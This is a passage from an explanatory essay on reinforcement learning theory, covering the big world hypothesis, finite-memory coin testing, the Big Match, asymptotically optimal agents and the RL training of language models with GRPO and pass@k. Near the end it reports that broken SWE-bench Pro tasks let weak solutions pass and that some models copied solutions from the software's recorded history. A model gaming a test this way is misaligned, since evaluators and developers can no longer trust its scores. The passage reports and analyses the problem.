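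p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where p is the probability of black given the full history and q is the agent's prediction. If the screen is black now, the next colour is black with probability 0.95. An agent that predicts 0.5 has an error of 0.49, and one that predicts 0.95 has an error of zero. For a fair coin, predicting 0.5 also has an error of zero, because nobody could do better from the history.

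Kumar and colleagues propose that in a good test world, extra capacity should always help the agent. They want the lowest possible error to fall in proportion to 1/cᵏ, where c is the agent's capacity and k is a fixed number above zero. If k is 1, ten times the capacity reduces that error to a tenth, however large the agent already is. In ordinary benchmarks, the benefit of extra capacity eventually shrinks very quickly.

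The error has two parts. *Forgetting* is the loss of useful information that the agent had a moment ago, such as the colour of a street it will visit again. *Implasticity* is the failure to take in useful information the agent has just seen, such as the colour of the street it is in now. An agent whose state stops changing forgets nothing, but it also takes in nothing new.

An agent can sometimes stop learning without doing worse, even when the world keeps offering useful information, because taking in one fact may mean dropping another. Suppose the colours in the town never change and each visit is to a street chosen at random from the 1,000. An agent with room for ten colours knows the answer on 1% of its visits, whichever ten it stores. Replacing one of them gains nothing, so the agent may as well stop after the first ten.

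Kumar and colleagues make endless learning a requirement for their test worlds because of such cases. They haven't proved that limited agents need it in every world. They also count any intake of information as learning, so by their definition an agent that copies each new colour by a fixed rule never stops learning.

Their example of a suitable world is Rule 110, a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The rule fits in eight bits, one for each combination of those three values, yet an infinite row that follows it can carry out any computation. An agent that sees only part of the row may know the rule perfectly and still fail to predict what comes next, because unseen cells affect the ones it can see.

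In the experiment, the row was a ring of 32 cells, and each network saw 16 of them. An influence travels one cell per step, so after eight steps unseen cells can affect every cell in view. When networks had to predict far ahead, doubling their size roughly halved the error. Some networks lost plasticity and stopped learning, and keeping them learning required a penalty that pulled their weights back towards their starting values.

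A ring of 32 cells has a finite number of possible states, about 4.3 billion, so a big enough agent could record every sequence and bring its error to zero. The pattern therefore can't continue indefinitely in the simulation, and it matches the requirement only over the range of sizes in the experiment.

### An agent built out of its own world

A limit of c bits is hard to measure or enforce in a real neural network, and someone has to choose c. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models the agent as a program running inside the environment, so that the limit would come from the world itself.

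One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns of cells can act as a universal computer, so any program can run somewhere on the grid. In this example, an agent is a finite patch of cells that receives inputs, updates its internal state and produces outputs, much like Abel and colleagues' bounded agent.

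Predicting a 10-by-10 patch of cells one step ahead requires the states of the 100 cells in the patch and the 44 cells bordering it. The border grows to 96 cells for two steps and 800 for ten. The patch can store only 100 bits, so it can't hold everything that might affect it even a few steps ahead. A larger patch could store enough to predict further ahead, but the grid outside it would still be infinite.

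Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process with infinitely many hidden states. They also prove that its finite size always limits what it can do, because some sequences of inputs and outputs are beyond its capacity. These results support the idea that a bigger agent would still be small relative to its world, but they don't yet show that it should keep learning.

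For that, the agent needs a goal. Lewandowski and colleagues introduce *interactivity*:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

Here K(future) is the length of the shortest program that prints the agent's inputs and outputs over a future period, and K(future | past) is the length of the shortest such program that can read the agent's past. Interactivity is therefore high when the agent's future is complex but its past makes that future predictable.

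The table gives rough values for three kinds of behaviour over the next 1,000 steps, with one bit per step.

| Behaviour | K(future) | K(future given past) | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints 0 every time | a few bits | a few bits | about 0 |
| Copies fresh coin tosses from outside | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 0 |
| Replays a random 1,000-bit sequence it has played before | about 1,000 | a few bits | about 1,000 |

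Lewandowski and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants, an agent's highest possible interactivity lies between some fixed fraction of its capacity and its full capacity. A larger agent can therefore achieve more interactivity. Their main theorem is that an agent seeking interactivity is suboptimal if it stops learning.

In the proof for agents in general, an agent "stops learning" when its internal state never changes again. Its output can then depend only on the current input, which makes complex behaviour much harder to produce. But the agent in the last row of the table plays the same sequence for ever and still scores close to the maximum for an agent that can store little more than 1,000 bits. It hasn't stopped learning in the proof's sense, because its internal state changes to track its place in the sequence. So this part of the theorem shows the value of using memory, but most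 people mean more than that by learning.

No program can compute K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues also define a version that an agent can estimate. The agent has a predictor that forecasts its own future behaviour. One copy of the predictor stays frozen while another keeps learning, and the agent's score at each step is

(error of the frozen copy)² − (error of the learning copy)²

If the frozen copy is off by 3 and the learning copy by 1, the agent scores 9 − 1 = 8. To score well over time, it has to behave in ways it can't predict yet but can learn to predict.

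If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is immediately zero. If the policy stops changing, the agent's behaviour becomes regular, and the predictor can converge on a forecast that needs no further correction. The frozen copy then does as well as the learning one, and the score falls to zero. In this version stopping does mean an end to learning, but the result is nearly built into the objective, because the agent scores only for the improvement that learning brings.

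### Linear and ReLU networks

Lewandowski and colleagues used this objective to test learning algorithms. In their experiment, the agent observes only its own actions, so all the change comes from the agent itself. Its predictor is a linear function, and its policy is a deep network.

They compared a policy network built from ReLU units, which output 0 for any negative input, with a purely linear one. A stack of linear layers can represent only a linear function, so the ReLU network is in theory more powerful.

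The linear network sustained its interactivity, while the ReLU network's collapsed. The linear network's actions formed a wave whose shape kept changing. A fixed linear predictor could follow the wave for a short stretch, but only a predictor that kept learning could follow all of it. The ReLU network's actions had no predictable pattern. Making the linear network wider helped slightly, and making it deeper helped a lot. Extra layers let a linear network change its function faster during training, although they don't let it represent anything new.

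Lewandowski and colleagues link the ReLU network's failure to loss of plasticity, which linear networks avoid. But the predictor was linear in both cases, so the test may favour policies whose actions a linear function can predict. The test also measures only how well an agent sustains this one objective, so a network that does badly on it might still do better at another task, such as driving a car.

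### A large world with a small answer

The theorem concerns agents that seek interactivity, which most agents do not. If the three-cell corridor runs as a program on the infinite grid, with its usual reward and discount factor, the agent is a tiny part of an infinite world, but its best policy is still to step right every time. That policy has almost no interactivity. An agent can therefore be embedded in a larger world, be optimal for its reward, and have finished learning.

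Lewandowski and colleagues allow the agent's inputs to include an external reward, but their theorem doesn't use one. They suggest adding interactivity to the ordinary reward to encourage exploration. They also speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity could learn any behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, including the behaviour that earns the most reward. Even if they are right about what such an agent could learn, it wouldn't follow that the agent has to keep learning afterwards. They call the link between interactivity and adaptability a speculative and philosophical thesis.

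To apply their conclusion to an external reward, someone would have to show that earning the reward requires endless new behaviour. Showing that the world is large isn't enough, as the corridor with 100 useless lamps illustrates.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the opposite view, that large models may one day simulate the world well enough. One argument for this opposite view is that the more tasks a model must solve, the fewer functions can solve them all, just as far fewer smooth curves pass through twenty points than through two. If the tasks are varied enough, they might push large models towards an accurate picture of the world. But this argument only concerns which functions remain, so a big-world advocate could reply that none of them will fit in any machine.

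*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accepts the big world hypothesis and agrees that more capacity alone may not be enough, but studies how a small, finite set of abstract states can support nearly optimal decisions in a world too large to model exactly. The agent has to build these abstract states itself and keep track of which one it is in. If the same abstract states work for small and large versions of a task, what the agent learns on the small version carries over to the large one.

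Suppose a sign at the start of a corridor tells the agent whether to turn left or right at the far end. The agent needs one bit to remember the sign, in a corridor of ten cells or ten million. It can learn the rule in the short corridor, stop learning, and walk the long one perfectly. If there were 1,000 signs at the start, each for a different junction further on, the agent would need 1,000 bits, and an agent with only ten bits of memory would have to guess most of the turns.

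## Problems whose best value can only be approached

In the corridor with 1,000 signs, an agent with ten bits of memory has to guess most of the turns, but there is still a best way to use those bits. Some problems have no best policy. For example, a machine might have a stop button and a counter that shows the current step. Pressing the button at step n ends the game and gives a reward of 1 − 1/n, so the reward is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10, and 0.99 at step 100. A player who never stops gets nothing.

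The best value is 1, but no policy achieves it because there is always a better choice, as in the number game, where a player could name any number below 1. Choosing the stopping step at random doesn't help, because an average of rewards below 1 is also below 1. Stopping at the first step numbered 1/ε or higher is an epsilon-optimal policy.

Policy iteration solved the three-cell corridor in three revisions, but it can fail here because it always switches to an action that looks slightly better. Suppose it starts from the policy "stop at once, whatever the step". At every step, waiting one more step and then stopping would earn more, so the first revision changes every step to "wait". The new policy never stops and earns 0.

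The guarantee of a best policy in a finite MDP relies on finitely many states and a discount factor below 1. This problem has infinitely many states, because the counter makes every step a new state, and it has no discounting. Adding either condition gives the problem a best policy. If the counter sticks at 1,000, the most a player can earn is 0.999, by stopping there. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best choice is to stop at step 4, which is worth 0.547, compared with 0.540 at step 3 and 0.525 at step 5.

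### Testing a coin with a few memory states

A limited agent can also lack a best policy in a problem that an unlimited agent solves perfectly. In one example, an agent watches endless tosses of a coin that lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, with both equally likely beforehand. After each toss, the agent guesses which bias the coin has. An agent that can count without limit will almost never be wrong in the long run, because the share of heads settles near 60% or 40%.

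Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out how well an agent with m memory states can do. After each toss, the agent moves to a new state by a rule that may involve chance but can't depend on how many tosses there have been. Each state comes with a fixed guess. The lowest long-run probability of error is

P\* = [2(π₀π₁γ^(m−1))^(1/2) − 1] / (γ^(m−1) − 1)

Here π₀ and π₁ are the probabilities of the two coins before the first toss. The symbol γ is not a discount factor here, but measures how much the tosses can reveal. Heads is 1.5 times as likely from the first coin as from the second, tails is 1/1.5 times as likely, and γ is the first ratio divided by the second, or 2.25. When both coins are equally likely beforehand, the formula simplifies to

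P\* = 1 / (γ^((m−1)/2) + 1) = 1 / (1.5^(m−1) + 1)

This gives an error of 0.4 with two states, about 0.31 with three, 0.16 with five and 0.025 with ten. (The formula doesn't apply when one coin is much more likely beforehand and the memory is small. If the odds are nine to one, an agent with two or three states does best to ignore the tosses and always guess the likelier coin.)

Two states are enough to reach an error of exactly 0.4, since the agent can remember the last toss. With three states, the agent can approach the bound but can't reach it. The states are in a row, labelled "tails coin", "unsure" and "heads coin". The agent moves one state to the right on heads and one to the left on tails. But at either end, when a toss contradicts the state's label, the agent leaves only with a small probability δ.

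If the coin favours heads, this agent spends 2.25 times as long at the correct end as at the wrong end, whatever the value of δ. Only the time in the middle state depends on δ. The agent has to guess there too, and it guesses wrong half the time, averaged over the two coins.

| δ | Long-run error | Average stay at the wrong end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3684 | 1.7 tosses |
| 0.1 | 0.3162 | 17 tosses |
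| 0.01 | 0.3086 | 167 tosses |
| 0.001 | 0.3078 | 1,667 tosses |
| 0 | 0.4 | forever |

The lower bound on the agent's error is 0.3077. Reducing δ toward 0 brings the error closer to this bound, but at δ = 0 the error jumps to 0.4, because the agent goes to whichever end the first toss points to and never leaves.

Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, explain why no design avoids this. Each state has a ratio of how often the agent is there with one coin to how often it is there with the other. When the states are ordered by this ratio, it grows by a factor of at most γ from one state to the next. An agent with three states could reach the bound only if the ratio grew by the full factor of γ² between the two end states and the agent spent no time in the middle one. But it needs the middle state to get from one end to the other. Without that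 state, it would have only two states, and the best possible error would again be 0.4.

No setting is best partly because the long-run error does not penalize waiting. If the test ended after exactly 1,000 tosses, the error would change without a jump as δ fell to zero, and some setting would be best. A best choice also exists when there are only finitely many options, as for a machine that can run only finitely many programs, but this agent can choose any probability. If it could not use chance, there would be only finitely many rules for m states, and one of them would be best.

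An agent with limited memory can do much worse when its rule must be deterministic. *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (Hellman and Cover, 1971) proves that for any memory size, there are problems where every deterministic rule of that size is barely better than guessing, while a randomized rule with two states is almost always right. *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (Hellman, 1972) shows that in any one problem, a fixed number of extra bits of memory makes up for the lack of randomization, however large the memory already is. The two results are consistent because the number of extra bits depends on the problem, and no single number is enough for all problems.

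The answer changes much more if the agent has a clock that gives the number of the current toss without using any of its memory. Thomas Cover showed in 1969 that four memory states are then enough to bring the long-run error to zero. His method divides the tosses into blocks and checks alternately for a block of all heads and a block of all tails. One bit records the current guess, and another records whether the run in the current block is still unbroken. A block of all heads sets the guess to "heads coin", and a block of all tails sets it to "tails coin".

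The blocks have to grow at the right speed. If the i-th heads block has about log₂ i tosses, the heads coin completes it with a probability of about 1/i^0.74, and the tails coin with a probability of about 1/i^1.32. Added up over all blocks, the first probabilities have an infinite sum and the second a finite one, so the heads coin completes infinitely many heads blocks and the tails coin only finitely many. The reverse holds for blocks of tails, so after some point the agent changes its guess only to the right answer. Koplowitz later reduced the number of states from four to three.

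A perfect rule exists if the agent has the clock. But a clock that never stops needs more and more memory, so Berg and colleagues count it as part of the agent's memory.

*Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026) covers a version of this problem in which each hypothesis allows a set of distributions, such as any coin that lands heads at least 60% of the time. It constructs a machine with one extra state that does at least as well in the worst case as any machine without the extra state.

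### The Big Match

The stopping problem has infinitely many states, and the agent in the coin test has too little memory. The Big Match, introduced by Dean Gillette in 1957, is a game with only three states in which one player has no best strategy even with unlimited memory.

In each round of a two-player game, the writer secretly writes 0 or 1, and the guesser guesses which. The guesser scores 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. This continues until the guesser first guesses 1, and the score from that round then repeats in every later round. The guesser wants the highest possible long-run average score.

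The writer can play optimally by tossing a fair coin in every round. The guesser then averages 1/2 whatever it does.

The guesser can also secure 1/2 if it knows how long the game lasts. It should say 1 with probability 1/(k + 1) when k rounds remain, according to *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* by Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman. In a two-round game, the probability is 1/3 in the first round and 1/2 in the second. If the writer starts with 1, the guesser has a 1/3 chance of two points, and otherwise scores nothing in the first round and half a point on average in the second. Its expected total is one point, or 1/2 per round. The expected total is the same if the writer starts with 0.

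Discounting also gives the guesser an optimal strategy. In each round, it should say 1 with probability 1/11 if the discount factor is 0.9, and with probability 1/101 if it is 0.99. This probability falls to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. As with δ in the coin test, the strategies keep getting better, but the strategy they approach, never saying 1, scores nothing against a writer who always writes 1.

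No other strategy secures 1/2 in the endless game either. Suppose the writer writes 1 in every round. If the guesser's strategy never says 1, it scores nothing. Otherwise, there is a first round in which it says 1 with some probability x above zero. The writer, who knows the strategy, can instead write 0 in that round and toss a fair coin from then on. The guesser then has a chance x of a permanent 0 and otherwise averages 1/2, so its expected average is (1 − x)/2, which is less than 1/2. In a short game, this trick would have a drawback for the writer, because a guesser who says 0 in that round gets a point, but one point does not change the average over an endless game.

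David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson proved in 1968 that the guesser can still get as close to 1/2 as it likes. Their strategies depend on the difference between the numbers of 0s and 1s written so far. One such strategy starts a score at 9, adds one for each 0 the writer writes and subtracts one for each 1. When the score is s, the guesser says 1 with probability 1/(s + 1)².

This strategy guarantees an average of s/(2(s + 1)), which is 0.45 from a score of 9. The first round, when the guesser says 1 with probability 0.01, shows why.

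- If the writer writes 1, the guesser has a 1% chance of a permanent win, and otherwise the score drops to 8, which guarantees 0.444. The total is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.444 = 0.45.
- If the writer writes 0, the guesser has a 1% chance of a permanent loss, and otherwise the score rises to 10, which guarantees 0.4545. The total is 0.99 × 0.4545 = 0.45.

The same calculation works at every score, so the writer cannot lower the guarantee. If the guesser says 0 forever, the score never runs out. The writer's 1s therefore never outnumber the 0s by more than nine, and the guesser averages at least 1/2. A starting score of 99 raises the guarantee to 0.495, but no starting score raises it to 1/2.

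The same rule guarantees only 0.25 from a score of 1. In a finite discounted MDP, one policy is best from every state, but games like this can lack even a near-optimal rule of that kind. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (2022) describes a version of the Big Match, with positions numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, in which the maximising player has no single rule based only on the current position that is close to optimal from every position.

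### How much the guesser has to remember

The difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s can grow as long as the game does, so the guesser's memory has to grow too. A clock alone can't replace that memory, because a guesser with only a clock has to fix in advance, for each round, the probability that it will first say 1 then. The writer can write 0 until nearly all of that probability has been used up, then write 1 forever. The guesser almost certainly ends up with a permanent 0 or an endless series of wrong guesses.

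A finite memory without a clock also can't guarantee more than the minimum score. For a long time, nobody knew whether the two together would do better. Hansen and colleagues proved that a clock and two memory states are enough to get as close to 1/2 as the guesser likes. Their strategy uses the clock to divide the game into longer and longer periods, and it ensures that the guesser eventually says 1 if the writer keeps writing 1 well over half the time.

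This strategy works only if the writer can't see the guesser's memory. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025), in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory*, prove that if the writer can see it, any finite number of memory states is worthless in the Big Match, even with a clock. They point out that this matters in practice for programs that keep backups, since an opponent who can read any one copy of a secret memory can exploit the strategy.

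Their main result covers all two-player games of this type, with finitely many states and actions and directly opposed interests. A player can get within any chosen ε of the best long-run average using memory that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, even if the opponent can see that memory. Going from a million rounds to a trillion only doubles the bound on memory. Earlier strategies that worked for all these games needed a number of memory states proportional to the number of rounds.

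The player acts in each round as if the game had a discount factor, which it adjusts to become more patient after good results and less patient after bad ones. In the Big Match, a less patient guesser chooses 1 more often. To save memory, the player updates its record of results only occasionally, at random, and in a way that keeps the record right on average. A finite secret memory is enough in the Big Match, but whether it is enough in every such game is still an open question.

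### Agents for every computable environment

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a design for an agent that starts knowing only that some computer program could produce its environment. It considers all such programs, gives shorter ones more weight, drops those that don't fit what it has seen, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across the programs that remain.

No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to determine which of the programs ever produce another output, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in general. AIXI is the best possible agent on average over all environments with the weights it uses, but that doesn't guarantee that it learns to act well in the one it is in. Hutter conjectured that it would, but Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that it may not, because it can stop exploring too early, like the corridor agent that tried the exit first and never found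 the goal.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards for learning to act well. Both use the gap, at each step, between the value of the agent's policy and the best value available from that point. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if this gap shrinks to zero in every environment of the class. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of the class, the average gap over all steps so far shrinks to zero. An agent with a gap of 0.5 at steps 1, 10, 100 and so on, and no gap in between, meets only the weak standard. Its average gap is down to 0.002 after 1,000 steps, but the gap itself returns to 0.5 at every later power of ten.

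Lattimore and Hutter considered all deterministic computable environments and proved that no computable agent meets either standard. For any such agent, an environment can run a copy of the agent to predict its next action, then give a reward of 1 for any other action. An agent that chooses at random also fails, because the environment can calculate the agent's probabilities and reward the less likely of two actions.

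They also proved that no agent, computable or not, meets the strong standard under any "reasonable" way of discounting. Agents that meet the weak standard exist for some kinds of discounting, including the usual constant discount factor, but no computer can run them.

In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) presented an agent called Inq that meets the strong standard in all computable environments, including random ones. This is consistent with the 2011 result because Inq chooses its actions partly at random, and that result covers only agents whose history fully determines their next action.

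Suppose an agent without randomness chooses repeatedly between two levers. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5, and lever B always gives 0. Each time the agent tries B, its value at that moment is at least 0.5 below the best. If it keeps trying B forever, the gap never shrinks to zero, so to approach the best value it must try B for the last time at some step T. A second world is the same up to step T, but B gives a reward of 1 afterwards. The agent has the same experiences in this world, so it never tries B again and earns half of what it could. An agent without randomness therefore can't approach the best value in both worlds.

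This argument does not apply to an agent that tries B with probability 1/t at step t. Its value is an average over its own random choices, so with a discount factor of 0.9, the gap in the first world is at most 0.005 just before it acts at step 1,000, and it shrinks to zero as t grows. But the probabilities 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity, so the agent is certain to try B again after step T and discover that B now gives a reward of 1. Inq uses a more elaborate rule and is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in.

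The 2011 result on computable agents doesn't conflict with Inq either, because no computer can run Inq. Cohen and colleagues say that no computable policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal for all computable environments.

Inq's guarantee also requires a bounded horizon, which means that there is a fixed limit on how far ahead the agent cares much about rewards, however old it gets. A constant discount factor of 0.9 satisfies this, since rewards more than 44 steps ahead always make up less than 1% of the total weight. If the agent gave half the weight at step t to rewards beyond step 2t, its horizon would grow with its age. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the guarantee would then fail, because the horizon could grow faster than the agent learns about effects that far ahead. They suspect, more tentatively, that no agent with an unbounded horizon could meet the strong standard.

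Even the strong standard is less demanding than it seems, because it judges an agent only against what is still possible from its current position. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that destroys itself on the first step and gets a reward of 0 forever. It counts as asymptotically optimal, since no policy could do better from there. To be sure of finding the best policy in every computable environment, an agent has to keep trying things whose effects it doesn't know, and some of them may be traps. Their paper, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), proves that under an assumption about the real environment, any such agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

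## Language models: questions with checkable answers and tasks without

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. In reinforcement learning terms, the text so far is the state, adding a token is the action, and these probabilities are the policy.

Developers first train a *base model* to predict existing text. Many then train it further on questions whose answers a program can check, such as sums or programming tasks. A perfect policy exists for these questions. For essays, medical advice or long projects, the reward is based on a judgment of the work, usually by another model, and a policy that maximizes that reward may still write badly.

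### One arithmetic question, step by step

Suppose the question is 17 × 24. The model writes eight solutions, each with its working, and two of them end in 408. The checker compares only the final number with the stored answer, so those two solutions get a reward of 1 and the other six get 0.

A common training method, GRPO, scores each answer against the rest of its group. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, give the formula, leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

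advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes every token in the right answers more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these advantages.

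In a simplified model whose only adjustable number is the log-odds of answering correctly, this update raises the chance of a right answer from 25% to 34% with a step size of 1. If later groups contain the expected share of right answers, the next three updates raise it to 45%, 58% and 69%. A real model has billions of weights and takes much smaller steps. Khatri and colleagues' standard setup for maths used 48 questions at a time, with 16 answers to each.

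If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the model. If the model gets a question right once in 1,000 attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 will contain a right answer. The model can't learn from the groups without one, just as the corridor agent couldn't learn from a goal it never found.

The checker also tests only the final answer. A model that writes 17 × 20 = 350 and 17 × 4 = 58, then adds them to get 408, earns the full reward because its two mistakes cancel.

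### What a perfect score is worth

For a fixed set of questions with correct stored answers, one perfect policy is to reply to each question with its stored answer. This earns 1 on every question, and no policy can earn more. (A model that picks tokens at random always leaves some probability on wrong ones, so its average stays slightly below 1. If it always takes the most probable token, it can reach 1 exactly.)

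There are 8,100 ways to multiply one two-digit number by another. A model that has memorised all 8,100 results gets a perfect score on them, and so does a model that has learned long multiplication. Their rewards are identical, so the reward does not favour the second model. But only the second model can work out 317 × 24, which is not among the memorised results.

Developers therefore test models on questions kept out of training, but this is hard to ensure when the questions are public. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* described a popular programming test as "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a newer one.

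Even a real improvement in one subject may not extend to others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many tasks outside maths, one model got better while the other got worse.

### Ceilings that move

In Hex, skill rose with training compute and then levelled off at perfect play. Khatri and colleagues found a similar curve for language models, but it levels off well below a perfect score. They tested their models on 1,000 maths questions held back from training and fitted this formula:

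R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of right answers after an amount C of training compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Their best recipe had a fitted ceiling of 0.61 in a comparison with other published methods. Suppose a model trained with it starts at 0.31, with B at 2 and C_mid at 4,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Its score is 0.46 after 4,000 GPU-hours, 0.55 after 8,000 and 0.59 after 16,000, and it never reaches 0.61.

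The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters for up to 16,000 GPU-hours. In the largest run, the researchers fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

Computing the model's last layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Precision matters because one piece of software generates the answers and another computes the training updates, and small rounding differences between the two distort the updates. Two newer update formulas, larger batches and a longer limit on the model's output also raised the ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and beat the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the training compute. Other choices, such as how to scale the advantages, mainly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling. Three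 runs of the same recipe gave an error margin of 0.02 for A.

A fitted ceiling therefore describes a model, a set of training questions and a training method together. The model that levelled off at 0.52 was able to do better, but stopped there partly because of rounding error. The effects of training choices also overlap. Once Khatri and colleagues combined all their preferred choices, undoing any one of them made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling.

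The held-back questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the curve doesn't predict how well a model will do on questions from other collections. With small batches, scores on the held-back questions kept rising after scores on other tests had stalled. Cheng and colleagues derived a closely related curve as an approximation and found that how well it predicted scores depended on the training questions and the subject tested.

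### New abilities or sharper old ones

Training might let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only make it more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these possibilities using *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

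Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this crossover in maths, programming and questions about images. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the working for the hardest problems on another test and found that the base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 out of 25. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning was "bounded by" that of the base model. Training on a stronger model's solutions did add new abilities.

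ProRL, another 2025 project, came to the opposite conclusion. According to Khatri and colleagues, it trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. If that is right, earlier experiments may have stopped training too soon.

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, re-examined the evidence and found much of it weak. Of nine published models tested at the usual limits on output length, only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and none did after a correction for testing several models. In one comparison, changing only the length limit changed the result, from no crossover at 8,000 tokens to an uncertain one at 16,000 and a supported one at 32,000. At 8,000 tokens, the base model hit the limit on 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for the trained version, and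 unfinished attempts usually count as wrong.

Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems with the longer limit. The two with 1.5 billion parameters, including ProRL's, fell behind their base model somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. The results did not show that the two with 7 billion parameters fell behind within 128 attempts.

The losses came from a small group of problems. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 out of 128 attempts. ProRL's model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. On average, training helped with hard problems, but for 2–3% of the problems that the base model could solve, the trained model settled on one wrong answer and repeated it. Even when Yang supplied the beginning of a correct solution, the model failed to recover on most of these problems.

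Other results from 2026 are also mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score by 2.1 percentage points at one attempt but lowered it from 66.7% to 63.3% at 64 attempts. Cheng and colleagues usually saw such losses in maths, but on a puzzle task that their base model rarely solved, training raised the score at 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

*KARL* (2026) describes search agents that did better with two attempts after training than with 16 before it. This is a large practical gain, but 16 attempts are too few to rule out the original agents overtaking the trained ones when both get more attempts. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), Bangera and Gupta report that training raised a small model's score at 256 attempts from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge, but by Yue and colleagues'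 test, a rise at many attempts is evidence against that.

Part of the disagreement is over what "new" means. A base model gives every text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve any problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training builds new skills out of simpler ones. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time, it solves the problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it succeeds about 12% of the time. The model could already do each step, but only after training is it reliable enough to solve the whole problem in practice.

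A crossover also shows that the trained policy isn't perfect on those problems. A perfect policy solves every problem on the first attempt, so no base model could overtake it, however many attempts each is allowed.

### When the checker is wrong

If the stored answer to 17 × 24 were mistakenly 418 instead of 408, training would reward the model whenever it wrote 418. The perfect policy for that reward would always give the wrong answer.

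Such errors are common in widely used tests. In SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, a model has to change real software, and hidden tests then check the result. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation it had given the test in February. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final judgment, and found 200 broken (27.4% of the 731), while experienced engineers counted 249 (34.1%).

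Some hidden tests checked for details that the task never mentioned, so working solutions failed. Others checked so little that incomplete solutions passed. Some task descriptions left out requirements or pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. A separate audit, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

The best models' scores on this benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Weak tests explain some of these passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models had also copied solutions from the software's recorded history.

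FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems from the research group Epoch AI, shows that a flawed test can still record real progress. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and Epoch's software checks the result. When the hardest problems, called Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best score on them was about 5%, according to henry (2026), *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%.

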